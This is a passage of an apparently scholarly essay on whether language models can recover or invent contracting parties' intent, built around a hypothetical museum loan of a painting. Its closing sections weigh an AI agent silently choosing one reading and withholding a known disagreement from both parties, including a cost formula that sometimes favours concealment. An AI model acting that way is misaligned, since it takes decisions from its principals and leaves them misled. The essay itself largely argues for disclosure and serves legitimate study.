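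Accuracy varied widely between the contracts. Laypeople got the artist's case right only 32% of the time, while the leading models exceeded 90%. *Contract MadLibs*, Hoffman's summary of the study, reports that lawyers did worse than laypeople on the bottle contract, at 37.5% against 61.6%. Most of the lawyers who got it wrong thought the tea company had to pay only for signed purchase orders, and their comments showed they took this to be the industry's default. They may have been right about the industry, but these parties had agreed on something else.

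### Predicting without the contract

A model could do well on this test without using the contract, by predicting what such contracts usually provide. To check, the researchers told the models that someone had failed to attach the contract, and gave them only its title and the questions. Accuracy fell from 88% to 68%. They also rewrote each contract so that it favoured the other side, and accuracy fell to 60%.

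When the text was removed, the models did as well as before on the law firm's fee and the bottles, but their accuracy on the artist's contract fell almost to chance.

Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about deals, and the rest from the wording of the particular contract. One way to get that figure is to compare the models' scores with the 25% that guessing would give. The models scored 43 points above that without the contract and 63 points above it with the contract, and 43 is about two-thirds of 63. But the estimate is an average over three very different contracts, so the agent can't use it to tell how far a prediction about this loan depends on the loan's own terms.

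The result for the rewritten contracts is harder to interpret. Hoffman says that when the document changed, the models switched to incorrect predictions, which suggests that the researchers still marked the answers against the original clause. If so, the 60% is how often the models kept to the original answer even though the rest of the contract now pointed the other way. The fall would show that they used the text, but they might still have given it too little weight. The paper calls the models "excessively obstinate" on this test.

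The researchers also worried that the models might just be good at spotting the right answer in a multiple-choice test, so they collected 145 further agreements, asked a yes-or-no question about who should win each dispute, and had the models write out the missing term. In an early set of 60 agreements, the models named the winner 76% of the time from a description of the dispute alone, and 82% of the time when they also had the contract. The contract made more difference in disputes that other models had mostly got wrong without it, raising accuracy from 26% to 49%, though that is still no better than tossing a coin. When the models wrote the term themselves, the contract raised their score from 53% to 61%, as marked by another model. The contract helped, but usually less than the models' general expectations did.

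### Terms that depart from the usual

To check whether their result depended on the first three contracts they chose, Arbel and Hoffman hid one clause in each of 119 commercial contracts that companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, most of them in 2026. The same six models were right 87% of the time. Companies filed 112 of the contracts after two of the models had finished training, and those two models did just as well on these contracts, so their accuracy didn't come from having seen the answers in training.

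The models did best on standard documents, with 98% on promissory notes and 95% on credit agreements. They did worse on terms that parties tend to negotiate individually, such as promises to cover the other side's losses, where they scored 61%.

The researchers then had a model sort the hidden clauses by whether they followed the usual market or legal default. Accuracy in recovering the clauses was 93.6% for those that followed the default and 59.8% for those that reversed it. The researchers treat this difference as suggestive, because even experts might sort the clauses differently. The percentages imply that only about 22 of the 119 clauses reversed a default, so the overall accuracy of 87% depends on most clauses having followed one. If half had reversed a default, the same two rates would have given an overall accuracy of about 77%.

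All six models missed the same five contracts, and in each one the hidden clause reversed a default. One clause let a licensee pass its rights on to anyone without the owner's consent. For two of these contracts, all six models chose the same wrong answer. The agent therefore can't treat matching answers from several models as independent confirmation, because the models may all be relying on the same idea of a normal deal.

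Arbel and Hoffman point out that a score of about 60% on unusual terms is still better than any group of people achieved. But the people's scores come from the three original contracts, and nobody tested lawyers on the 22 or so clauses that reversed a default, so the comparison doesn't show whether a model or a lawyer is better at recognising an unusual deal.

The models also failed a follow-up question about what price the bottle maker could charge. The hidden clause let the bottle maker choose between current prices and the cost of raw materials plus storage. In 84 runs, the models correctly answered that the tea company must pay, but they never gave the right price, and in 81 of those runs they chose the price printed in the first section of the contract. People did much better on this question. Across all three contracts, though, the models got both questions right 54% of the time, compared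 with 26% for people.

A model might therefore correctly predict that the parties to the loan would have allowed a tour but be wrong about who would have paid for the insurance. The agent would need to check each part of the predicted term separately.

### Something to check the answers against

The experiment responds to the objection that sensible results from a language model are not proof of correct ones. Arbel and Hoffman (2024) conceded this in *Generative Interpretation*, where they argued that language models could help courts interpret contracts. One of their examples was the dispute over whether "flood" in insurance policies covered the water that broke through the levees of New Orleans during Hurricane Katrina. Proof would require a "ground truth", an independent standard for the right answer.

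Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that no experiment can show that a model's interpretation is correct, because legal meaning has no ground truth that anyone can consult. If there were one, they add, nobody would need to interpret legal texts. In their view, researchers can measure only how closely a model matches other evidence of meaning, such as dictionaries, surveys and judges' opinions.

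They also criticise the models' reliability, because small changes in the wording of a question can change the answer. But even a perfectly stable method could measure the wrong thing. For example, a larger sample would make a survey of people's beliefs about the temperature of the sun's surface more reliable, but the survey would still measure their beliefs rather than the temperature.

Matching judges' decisions doesn't solve the problem either. The appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky had the model Claude decide 37 cases already decided by the US Supreme Court, and it reached the same result in 27. In the other ten, he often found Claude's analysis more persuasive than the Court's. Grimmelmann and colleagues point out that he was then measuring accuracy by his own judgement rather than the Court's. Hoffman admits that the objection at first stumped him and Arbel. Their earlier work had shown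 that models could match judges, but a court's ruling that a flood includes water released by human error doesn't show that the people who bought the insurance meant that.

When a term is hidden and readers try to predict it, their predictions can be checked against what the parties wrote instead of a judge's opinion. This is a good reply to the claim that no standard exists. The signed contract gave the agency a right to its commission, whatever anyone thought about it, so whether a reader predicted that right is a matter of fact.

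However, someone still has to interpret the hidden clause to decide which answer is correct. The full clause in the bottle contract let the manufacturer charge for stock it held because of a forecast if, among other possibilities, it had held that stock for more than three months. The researchers marked "yes" as correct if the reason was that the tea company had given a forecast, and as wrong if the reason was that the manufacturer had held the bottles for a long time. They admit that the second reason is tempting and that the clause's grammar is awkward. On one natural reading, the manufacturer needed both the forecast and the long holding period to charge, so even people who had read the whole clause could disagree about the right answer. Most of the hidden clauses were probably clearer, but recovering a contract's literal terms doesn't always settle what they mean.

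Grimmelman and colleagues also warn that a model's score on a legal test may not predict its accuracy on a different task. This problem is more serious for the loan, because predicting a term that both sides accepted differs from finding out whether they agreed.

### What the hidden terms had in common

In every contract in the study, the researchers hid a term that the parties had agreed on, such as the commission clause that the artist and the agency signed. The collector and the museum, however, signed no term about touring.

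Suppose a researcher hid the loan's display clause and asked a model to restore it. Even if the model restored the exact words, "shall be kept on public display", the agent still wouldn't know whether the painting may go on tour.

In the artist's case, a model also couldn't answer that the parties had never agreed about cancellations, because under the four options the agency got nothing, part of its commission or all of it. The high scores therefore don't show whether a model would notice that two parties understood their contract differently.

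A hidden term can also leave traces elsewhere in the document, as when the section on accidents mentioned the agency's commission, but a term the parties never discussed leaves none. Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge this problem but think written terms could be either easier or harder to predict than unwritten ones. Parties tend to write down what isn't obvious, which should make written terms harder to predict. But models have been trained on many written terms, and the gaps that reach court may more often concern events nobody foresaw or disagreements the parties chose not to resolve.

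The researchers claim that the rest of the contract is useful evidence if the parties never thought about a question, or had an understanding that they didn't bother to write down, but not if they chose to leave a disagreement unresolved. In that last case, the researchers write, "there is no convergent preference to recover". So if the collector and the museum struck out their rival phrases, the researchers' account implies that no prediction could reveal what the two had agreed.

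The method is more promising if nobody had thought about touring. A prediction that lenders and museums usually allow tours with the museum's consent would be some evidence of what these parties would have agreed. But if someone had mentioned touring before they signed, the collector and the museum might have discovered that they disagreed and reached a deadlock instead of settling on consent. Arbel and Hoffman accept that their experiment provides little evidence about terms on which the parties would have disagreed. The agent would therefore need evidence about how these two bargained, as well as a prediction about what most people write.

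### One-off deals

Arbel and Hoffman also doubt that their method suits one-off deals between people from different communities. One of their examples is a dispute between an Orthodox cantor and a Miami Beach hotel about whether his engagement for Passover obliged the hotel to hold a second Seder, the festival's ritual meal. Orthodox and Reform Jews differ on this, and a model that relied on ordinary hotel contracts could easily miss the difference. They also cite the dispute over the meaning of "chicken".

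The same problem could arise when a private collector lends a painting to a museum. The model's most likely mistake would be to predict the term of a typical loan when this one was unusual. Suppose most of the loan agreements in its training data were museums' own forms, which usually require a borrowed painting to stay in the building. The model might then predict that the loan forbade a tour, although this collector had lent the painting only because the museum had seemed happy for it to travel. If the agent called that prediction the spirit of the loan, it would be attributing other museums' habits to these two parties.

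The agent could repeat one of the researchers' checks by asking the model for a prediction with and without the contract. If the contract changed the answer, the agent could look for the passage that made the difference and show it to the parties. If the answer stayed the same, the prediction might still be right, as it was for the law firm's fee, but the agent would have no sign that it reflected anything about this particular loan.

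For singular deals, Arbel and Hoffman would use AI only if the parties had asked for it in a "choice of model" clause, which names the model whose predictions should count. They expect such parties to run the model before signing to see how it would fill each gap. If both liked the result and left the gap alone, the prediction would arguably be part of their agreement. But one of them might have disliked it and said nothing to avoid putting the deal at risk. The signed contract would look the same in both cases. Hoffman accepts that enforcing the prediction would then reward whichever party liked it.

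### Contracts written by AI agents

Arbel and Hoffman attribute the models' success to the way people bargain. The terms of a deal depend on one another. For example, a party that accepts more risk will usually want a better price. The visible terms therefore carry information about the hidden one. They compare a contract to a weak radio signal that a good receiver can reconstruct from the parts that survive.

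The comparison assumes that a person intended the clause. If AI agents negotiate and write a contract, it may contain clauses that no person has read or thought about. Another model might still predict those clauses accurately, but that would no longer be evidence of what any person intended. Models trained on similar documents might also write more typical clauses than people do, in which case prediction scores would rise but be weaker evidence of anyone's intentions.

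The law of agency explains why a person can be bound by a contract their agent made but, according to Arbel and Hoffman, not what a clause meant to a person who had never considered it. They suggest courts may have to look instead at the instructions each side gave its AI system, though they don't claim to have worked out how.

Suppose the collector had told one system to get the painting seen by as many people as possible, the museum had told another to find a picture for its school programme, and the two systems had agreed on the words "kept on public display". The instructions would show that the collector and the museum had different aims, probably more clearly than the records of most human negotiations do. But they wouldn't show that either the collector or the museum had any view about touring. If the systems had argued about touring and dropped the subject without telling anyone,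 their messages would record a deadlock that neither the collector nor the museum knew about.

### The missing test

To test whether a model can recognise a divergence, researchers need agreements for which somebody recorded what each side understood. The signing-day interviews would provide them. Court files may contain others, where each side's private notes from before the signing became evidence. Hoffman mentions an almost ideal case. Two parties disagreed about a possible event, and each signed a version containing their own term, kept it to themselves, and began to perform the contract. Famous cases, such as the one about the two ships called Peerless, would be less useful because a model has probably read about them.

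Real agreements would be harder and slower to collect than invented contracts that volunteers negotiate in a laboratory, but they would be more convincing. Arbel and Hoffman object that the laboratory approach turns contracts into the kind of game economists study.

For the loan, the model could choose between five answers:

- both parties understood that the painting could tour
- both understood that it could not
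- they understood the clause differently
- neither had considered touring
- the documents don't show which of these is true

The researchers would first give the model only the contract, then add the letters and drafts. The contract might fit several of the first four answers, in which case the last answer would be correct. A model that reported a divergence from the contract alone would be guessing, even if the parties' private notes proved it right. Once the letters revealed two understandings, the model would have to report both and attribute each to the right party.

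Asking for probabilities wouldn't be enough. Arbel and Hoffman imagine a model that gives an 87% probability to one reading of a clause and 11% to another. Such figures might reflect uncertainty about which reading both parties shared, or they might mean that each party probably had a different one. The agent would need to distinguish these cases, because more evidence might reveal a shared reading only in the first case.

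The test should also include agreements that both sides understood in the same way. Suppose there are 80 of these and 20 that the sides understood differently, and the letters and drafts are enough to tell them apart. A model that always reports a single shared reading, and picks the right one for 90% of the 80, scores 72 out of 100 despite missing every divergence. A model that always reports two readings finds all 20 divergences but wrongly reports one in each of the other 80 agreements. The researchers should therefore publish a model's accuracy on each group separately.

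Some of the 80 shared understandings should be unusual. If a collector and a museum had agreed over lunch that a loaned painting could travel, although most such loans forbid it, the correct answer would be that they shared one understanding. A model that relied too heavily on typical loans might attribute the usual understanding to the museum and wrongly report a disagreement.

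## Whether a model finds a purpose or invents one

A model can also make the opposite mistake and report a shared purpose that the collector and the museum never had. Suppose the agent asks a language model, "What was the purpose of this loan?" The question assumes it had one. The model has little information about these two parties, so it relies on what loans of paintings are usually for. It answers that the purpose was to bring the work to the public while keeping it safe, and adds three fluent paragraphs citing the display clause and the insurance schedule. The agent then files this as a finding about the collector and the museum, although the same answer would suit almost any loan of a painting.

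The best evidence for this account concerns models' reliance on what is typical. In Arbel and Hoffman's tests, models restored hidden terms far better when those terms followed a usual default. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a chatbot's plausible account of a word's meaning probably draws on what people say about language, as in dictionaries and online discussions, rather than on how they use it. Similarly, a model's account of the loan might come from what museums publish about why they borrow pictures.

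The reasons a model gives may also differ from what produced its answer. Arbel and Hoffman cite work by Yanda Chen and others on models that had relied on hints to reach their answers. In most settings, the models mentioned those hints less than a fifth of the time. So a paragraph about the insurance schedule doesn't show that the schedule affected the answer. The agent could test this by removing the schedule and asking again.

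It is less clear that people would accept the result. In one experiment that Arbel and Hoffman cite, laypeople gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm. In another, people saw judges who relied on their own expertise as more legitimate than judges who used AI. The collector remembers making the loan and might reject the model's account of it, while a new museum director has no such memory and is more likely to believe the file.

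The effect of asking a model for "the purpose" is still conjecture. Researchers could test it by giving a model the same documents twice, asking once what the parties' purpose was and once whether they shared one.

### Asking the same question in other words

Several researchers have tested whether models change their answers when only the wording of the question changes. These tests are relevant to invented intent because rewording a question adds no evidence about the parties, so if the answer changes, something other than that evidence determined it.

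The legal scholar Jonathan Choi took five disputes from Arbel and Hoffman's earlier work and had models answer 2,000 paraphrases of each. He found that the answers were highly sensitive to phrasing. Arbel and Hoffman reply that he measured how widely the models' judgements spread, not how often their verdicts changed. For example, a model could move from 95% to 70% in favour of the insurer, and the insurer would win both times.

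From Choi's figures, they calculate that GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on at most 1.8% of the paraphrases in one dispute, at most 3% in another, and between 2% and 9% in a third. In the remaining two, it changed its verdict on 28–52% and 31–47%, which is close to tossing a coin. They add that all five disputes came from the most contested questions that reach appeal courts, and that Choi did not let the models reason before answering.

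This correction is fair, and it suggests that models would answer everyday questions about cleaning or lighting more consistently. It is less reassuring about the tour, which may be closer to the two disputes where the verdict kept changing. Even a model that always reached the same verdict might just be giving a stock answer about every loan of a painting.

Arbel and Hoffman also argue that people vary just as much. Choi had asked people and models questions such as "is a taco a sandwich?". Arbel and Hoffman calculate that a typical person's answer was 21 to 23 percentage points away from the average human answer, while three recent models were 19.7 to 24.1 points away. Asking one of these models was therefore about as good a guide to public opinion as asking one stranger. But this comparison measures differences between people, while the paraphrases tested whether one model's answers were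 consistent. The equivalent test would ask one person the same question in different words. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, point out that researchers have largely assumed, without testing, that only models are so sensitive to wording.

Purushothama and colleagues used many more disputes. They took 138 insurance stories, with people's answers, from the larger study of false consensus bias, and asked GPT-4 and 14 models with publicly available weights whether the policy covered each loss, using nine question formats. In one story, based on a real case, a contractor whose insurance covers "landscaping" installs a trampoline in a family's garden, and a child is later hurt on it. The researchers asked whether the contractor was covered, "yes or no", then "no or yes", whether he was *not* covered, whether the model agreed or disagreed that he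 was, and which of two options was right, in either order. Someone with a settled view of what "landscaping" means would give the same verdict every time.

Slight changes of format could lead the models to very different conclusions. Their judgements were "at best moderately correlated" with people's, and only for some models in some formats.

These results may exaggerate the problem for newer models that reason at length. The researchers took the probability of the first word, yes or no, as the model's judgement. Arbel and Hoffman cite research in which the most likely first word and the written answer disagreed more than 60% of the time. Purushothama and colleagues compared their measure with answers extracted by hand and found their measure more robust. But Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, found that much of models' apparent sensitivity to wording on standard benchmarks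 disappeared when another model marked the answers. Those benchmarks don't test disputes over what a contract means, so we don't know whether the same would hold for the loan.

Other researchers have tried to steer models towards a particular answer. In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) responded to Kevin Newsom, an American appeals judge who had asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". They showed that very subtle changes to such a question, which a judge might make by accident, could lead to opposite results. They call this "prejudiced prompting". They tested only two disputes, so their results don't show how often such steering works.

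The collector, unlike a judge, has a reason to try twenty versions of a question. Suppose a model's answer favours the museum on 97% of paraphrases. A collector who tries paraphrases at random would need 23 attempts for a better than even chance of at least one favourable answer. Arbel and Hoffman would require anyone who relies on a model in court to disclose the model, its version, the exact question and any other instructions, so that the other side could run its own query. That would help the museum, but it wouldn't reveal the answers the collector had discarded unless the rules required those too.

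### Stories about people who aren't there

In these tests, the models were usually interpreting words, but in *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) asked models about people's intentions. They wrote 24 short questions about ambiguous social situations, such as a supervisor being unusually cold in two meetings although nothing explicit has happened. They chose situations that had several possible explanations and where nobody could check what the other person had meant. They put each question to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash and collected 72 responses.

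The researchers counted only 9 responses that left the matter open, while 29 settled on a single account of what had happened or what the other person meant. In 63, the recommended course of action made sense only on one reading of the situation. They also counted 63 responses that used words such as "maybe" but were still organised around one explanation. Asked about a woman who had laughed all evening but left without mentioning another meeting, Gemini wrote that there was "a strong possibility she's interested in seeing you again".

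The published counts are not quite consistent. Only nine responses gave no such advice, eight from Claude and one from GPT. But all except two of Claude's responses favoured an explanation while wording it cautiously. If both counts are right, at most three responses avoided both faults, so the figure of nine may be too high.

The researchers wrote half the questions in the first person and half from an outsider's point of view.

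| What the model did | First-person questions (36 responses) | Third-person questions (36 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Built the narrator's suspicion into a fuller story | 13 | 7 |
| Replaced it with a different, equally confident story | 3 | 6 |
| Settled on one account in either way | 16 | 13 |

The narrator's perspective therefore had more effect on which story the model produced than on whether it produced one. The difference was largest in the questions about teachers and students, where the model developed the narrator's suspicion in four of nine first-person responses and none of the nine third-person ones.

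Yuan and colleagues present the study as exploratory. One of them coded all the responses, they used models from March 2025, and they told each model that it was helping someone interpret an ambiguous situation. The figure of 9 in 72 is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often today's models would leave the purpose of a contract open. But the pattern closely fits the account of invented intent, and it gives the agent a reason not to treat "perhaps" in a model's answer as a sign that the model has left the question open.

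### Predicting that people will disagree

The agent could instead ask the model how much readers would disagree about the clause. The evidence that models can answer this is mixed. Arbel and Hoffman report that Johannes Kruse accurately simulated 2,835 people's answers about ordinary meaning by giving AI agents different demographic profiles. Purushothama and colleagues found much weaker correlations, using different models and a different method.

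*LEXam* (2025), a set of tests based on 340 law exams, bears on the question indirectly. It compared models' marks with experts' marks on the same answers, and the largest gaps came where the experts disagreed more with one another. This is partly because no single mark can match two examiners who gave a four and an eight. To learn whether a model can foresee such a split, researchers would have to ask it to predict both marks.

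In *Beyond Words*, Scher (2026) tested whether GPT-4 Turbo could tell ambiguous legal text from clear text, using eight cases from a federal appeals court. The model's answers differed from the court's half the time. Eight cases are very few, and a court can call a text clear when ordinary readers are divided over it, but the result provides no evidence that this model could reliably tell when to leave a question open.

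Even an accurate forecast would have the same limit as a survey, because it would describe the public rather than the collector and the museum.

### Different models, different ideas of a contract

Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a contract is a promise that people ought to keep or a choice between performing and paying damages. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner describes an experiment in which he and Matthew Krzus tested this by asking five models whether a party should break a contract to take a better offer if it could fully compensate the other side. They collected 158,388 decisions.

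GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 71.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. Every model had correctly calculated the point at which breaking the contract became profitable, so the difference didn't come from arithmetic errors. Telling the models to act as the client's attorney raised the rate by 24.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1, lowered it by 21 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and didn't change it for GPT-5.

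Rizner works for a company that sells legal software, and the study is a working paper. It also concerns whether to keep a contract, not what the contract means. A model that treats contracts as priced options might read the display clause as something the collector can pay to escape, but the study didn't test that. Older evidence about judging points the same way. In *Judge AI*, Posner (Eric Posner, not the judge in the Colfax case) and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a case that professional judges and students had also decided. Like the students, the model followed precedent and ignored sympathy, while the judges did the opposite. Posner and Saran tried changing the model's instructions to make it behave more like the judges, but this didn't work.

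Models can also disagree about how to apply a written rule. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports that models' judgements became more consistent when the researchers rewrote ambiguous rules or told the models which method of interpretation to follow. The agreement then comes partly from whoever chose the wording or the method. If the agent switches models, changes nothing else and gets a different reading of the loan, the change reflects a difference between the models and gives no new evidence about the parties.

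### Two parties with two answers

Suppose the collector and the museum each consult a model before they speak to the agent. The collector writes that the museum won't let the painting tour, although the whole point was for people to see it. The museum writes that the collector wants to take the painting away from local schools for half a year, although the whole point was to teach them. Both accounts are honest, and each includes the purpose its author hopes the model will confirm. Each party may then get a reply that the spirit of the loan favours it.

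Both parties could get support for their side even if they used the same model. Suppose, for illustration, that a model builds on the asker's story as often as it did in the first-person social questions, 13 times in 36, and that the two conversations are independent. It would then support both sides in about 13% of disputes. The rate could be higher if the parties used models with different leanings, or if either party kept asking until it liked the answer. It would be lower if both pasted in the full contract and asked a neutral question.

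The two answers could do more harm than two private opinions. People already overestimate how many others share their reading of a contract, and each party now also has a reasoned opinion that seems to come from an outsider. The museum may conclude that the collector is acting in bad faith, when the collector has only asked a similar question from the other side.

The shared agent could introduce the same bias without taking sides. The collector asked for the tour, so the agent receives the collector's description of the dispute first. If the agent copies that description into its question to the model, the museum starts at a disadvantage.

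### Naming the model in the contract

The parties could prevent some of this by agreeing in advance which model to ask. Rizner suggests that they consider naming a "model of record". Arbel and Hoffman draft a "Choice of Model" clause, which they compare to contracts that specify which dictionary governs disputed words. In its simplest version, disputes about an omitted or ambiguous term go "in the first instance" to a named model, which the parties use under an agreed procedure.

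Such a clause would stop the collector from choosing a favourable model after the quarrel had begun. It would also need to specify the wording of the question, because the same model can give different answers when the question is phrased differently. The parties could write the question together when they sign, or require the agent to ask several versions and report how often the answer changed.

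The model may not last for the full five years of the loan. Arbel and Hoffman think that a clause naming a model without a version should cover its successors, unless the parties say otherwise. The collector and the museum might then test the model before signing and be satisfied with its answer about touring, but a later version could give the opposite answer in the fourth year. They could name a specific version instead, but the company that runs it might withdraw it.

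Using a panel of models protects against error less than it seems to, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In Arbel and Hoffman's study of 119 contracts, a panel that needed a strict majority gave no answer on eight of them. Arbel and Hoffman therefore advise parties to specify how to combine the answers and what to do if there is no majority, and to treat disagreement among the models as a reason to examine the question more closely.

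A clause like this can give the agent authority to apply the model's reading, but a predictable reading isn't necessarily the parties' purpose. If they had agreed to settle disputes about touring by tossing a coin, the result would bind them, but it wouldn't show what they had meant.

The model's reading can also be the parties' purpose if they tested the model before signing and told each other they were happy with its answer about touring. If they named a well-known model only because their lawyers' standard form did, they shared an intention to use that model but perhaps no intention about the tour. The agent's record should then read "the named model allows this tour" rather than "the parties meant to allow it".

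### Changing the evidence

A reading found in the evidence should change when the evidence about these parties changes. The agent can check this with invented documents, kept out of the real file. It might add an email in which the museum's director tells the collector that a tour would be fine, then replace it with one in which the collector promises that the painting will stay put for the schools. If the model gives the same answer both times, that answer doesn't depend on what the two told each other. Arbel and Hoffman ran a test of this kind with rewritten contracts.

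The answer should also stay the same if the evidence has not changed. The agent can test this by rewording the question, or by presenting it as coming from the museum instead of the collector.

A model could pass both checks and still give weak evidence too much weight. For example, it might change a refusal to permission because of a Christmas card in which the director hopes that "many more people will enjoy the picture." The card is evidence about these parties, but it is far too weak to justify that change. So the agent should test the model with weak documents as well as strong ones.

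The hardest case is a file whose documents conflict. Suppose the director sends an email allowing a tour, the collector sends one promising that the painting will stay put, and the two emails cross on the same afternoon. Neither party replies. The model should report what each email supports and leave the question open. If it answers that the spirit of the loan allows a three-month tour, it has proposed a compromise that appears in neither email. But if the agent then adds a reply in which the director writes, "Thank you, let's keep it here as you suggest", that reply resolves the conflict, and the model would be ignoring evidence if it still reported one.

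## Whether an AI should report the divergence or choose a reading

Suppose the agent has read the file and concluded that the collector and the museum probably understood the display clause differently. It could administer the loan according to the reading it thinks better, without mentioning the problem, or it could tell the parties that their understandings differ.

### The case for telling the parties

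The main argument for reporting the divergence is that the agreement belongs to the collector and the museum. They made it, bear its consequences, and can change it whenever they both want to. If the agent notices that they disagree and doesn't tell them, it takes over a decision that is theirs.

Choosing a reading silently also favours one party. If the agent treats the clause as forbidding tours, the museum keeps the painting for five years and the collector never learns there was anything to dispute. The collector may not even ask for a tour, because the agent's calendar shows the painting as unavailable. Someone who loses an open argument can at least appeal or ask for something in return.

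Correcting the divergence early also usually costs less. On signing day, the parties could have settled the matter by adding "in the museum" or "in any city". By the second year, the museum has booked school visits and the collector may have promised the painting to three galleries, so either answer will cost someone money.

### Ambiguity collapse

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) calls this kind of silent choice "ambiguity collapse". It occurs when a language model settles on one of several legitimate interpretations of a term, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally work out its meaning. The paper excludes terms that clearly have one correct sense in context. So if the evidence showed that both parties had understood "display" in the same way, an agent that adopted their reading would not be collapsing an ambiguity.

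People and institutions settle ambiguous terms all the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think language models are different because they are so easy to consult that the same habits of interpretation affect a vast number of questions. People also tend to accept a model's polished reply as the answer, whereas they might argue with a colleague's opinion. A court that interprets a contract gives reasons under its own name and can be overruled, but a chatbot's reading usually comes with no such procedure.

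They list nine kinds of harm, some of which concern education or public debate. Three bear directly on agreements.

They call one of these *normative smuggling*: the model relies on a value judgment to choose a reading, then presents the result as neutral. In their example, a hiring manager asks which candidate is the most qualified. "Qualified" could refer to productivity, leadership or getting on with the team, but the model may just name somebody, leaving the manager to think the assessment was objective. The agent would do the same if it wrote in the loan file that "on public display" means "accessible to visitors at the borrowing institution". This definition appears neutral but ranks the museum's interest in keeping the painting above the collector's interest in showing it to more people.

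Another harm is that the power to settle what a term means passes from people who have to answer for their interpretations to the companies that design and deploy models. If the collector and the museum disagreed, they would ordinarily talk, and if that failed, a judge would decide and explain why. If the agent silently chooses a reading, the outcome may depend on how a company trained its model, although neither party chose that company to settle their dispute. This objection is much weaker if the contract authorises the agent to interpret the clause.

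The remaining harm is *coalition fracture*, in which defining a term precisely destroys cooperation that depended on its vagueness. Protesters with grievances about debt, housing and wages could all march behind the slogan "we are the 99%" because it was vague. Diplomats rely on the same effect when they deliberately leave a clause ambiguous. Once a system makes the term precise, the coalition's members discover that they had meant different things by it.

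However, an agent could also fracture the coalition by reporting the divergence. If it announces that the collector and the museum read the clause differently, it reveals the disagreement just as surely as if it had ruled for one of them. Hidden value judgments and lost authority are reasons to tell the parties, but the risk of fracturing the coalition is sometimes a reason to leave the clause alone.

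Gur-Arieh and colleagues also reject the solution of making models more consistent. They argue that disagreement between models over ambiguous rules, which He and colleagues had treated as a problem to remove, can reflect a real choice between defensible readings. If every model gave the same answer, the choice would still exist, but nobody would notice it. So the agent shouldn't keep quiet about the tour just because five models agree on what "display" means.

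Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how often these harms occur. They also accept that models often have to choose one interpretation to be useful, and that this is a problem only if it causes one of those harms.

### The case for choosing

People use assistants to have fewer decisions to make. Suppose the agent asked both parties all 1,000 of the questions imagined earlier, and each answer took ten minutes. Each party would spend about 167 hours answering over five years, although their understandings differed on only 20 of the questions. They would probably soon start approving whatever the agent sent without reading it, and might approve something important by accident.

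Some decisions can't wait for an answer from the parties. If water comes through the gallery ceiling at two in the morning, the agent may have to send the painting to a store room, even though the public can't see it there. The museum's director and the collector may both be asleep, and the painting could be ruined before either replies.

Pointing out a difference can also end an arrangement that was working. The collector may never want a tour, or may want one only in the last year, when the museum no longer minds. If the agent raises the subject in the first month, each side has to take a position and may feel obliged to defend it later. The agent could even create a disagreement, because a collector who had never thought of touring might start to want it when asked.

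These arguments support an agent that stays quiet about small or remote differences. They don't show that it should stay quiet about the tour once the collector has asked for one, because by then the parties are already in dispute.

### A rule for deciding when to ask

A simple calculation can illustrate the considerations on both sides, but it is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the quantities for real agreements. Let *p* be the chance that the parties' understandings differ on a point that matters, *L* the loss from acting on a reading that one of them rejects, and *c* the burden of asking. If their understandings do differ, let *q* be the chance that learning this breaks the arrangement, and *B* the loss if it does.

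If the agent chooses silently, the expected loss is *pL*. If it asks, it certainly pays *c*, and it also risks breaking the arrangement, at an expected loss of *pqB*. Asking is therefore better when *pL* is greater than *c* + *pqB*, which is the same as

*p*(*L* − *qB*) > *c*.

Suppose that *L* is 40, *c* is 1 and *B* is 100, in thousands of pounds.

| Situation | *p* | *q* | *p*(*L* − *qB*) | Ask? |
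|---|---|---|---|---|
| A likely difference that the loan would probably survive | 0.3 | 0.05 | 10.5 | Yes |
| A likely difference that could well end the loan | 0.3 | 0.5 | −3 | No |
| An unlikely difference that the loan would probably survive | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.7 | No |

The last row uses the rate of 20 differences in 1,000 questions and shows why the agent shouldn't ask about everything. When *p* is 0.3, the agent should switch from asking to staying silent once *q* reaches about 0.37.

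The second row has the odd implication that the calculated case for hiding a disagreement gets stronger as the agent becomes surer that it exists. This is because a higher *p* makes the result more negative when *qB* is greater than *L*. If *p* rose from 0.3 to 0.6, the result would fall from −3 to −6.

One problem is that the formula assumes the parties will never discover the difference themselves. Suppose there is an 80% chance that they would, and that discovery, like disclosure, would break the loan half the time. Silence then has a 40% chance of breaking the loan, so disclosure adds only ten percentage points to the risk. Replacing 0.5 with 0.1 gives 0.3 × (40 − 10), or 9, so the agent should ask after all. The parties may also be angrier when they learn that the agent knew.

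### What the parties are entitled to know

Even with better estimates, the rule ignores that the parties have a claim to know what they are bound by. Suppose *q* is high because the museum would send the painting back if it learned that the collector expected to take it on tour. The rule counts the end of the loan as a loss of 100, but the museum would have chosen to end it. An agent that keeps quiet to avoid that loss keeps the museum in a deal it would leave if it knew what the collector expected. A doctor who hid a side effect because the patient might stop taking the pills would make a similar mistake, even if the pills did more good than harm.

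This claim doesn't require the agent to report every quibble. If the parties left touring open on purpose, they already know that the clause doesn't settle it, so the agent hides nothing by staying silent. The argument about useful ambiguity is therefore strongest when the parties chose the ambiguity, and much weaker when each sincerely believes that the other shares its reading, because the agent's silence then leaves them mistaken.

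The calculation is a reasonable guide to which small matters deserve an interruption. But if there is a large difference that neither party knows about, such as whether the painting can leave for six months, the agent should tell them even if the calculation comes out against it. The parties can also set the threshold themselves. They might ask to hear about anything that would move the painting out of the building or cost more than £1,000, and leave the rest to the agent. It is better for the parties to agree not to hear about minor differences than for the agent to decide this for them.

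### When the AI works for one side

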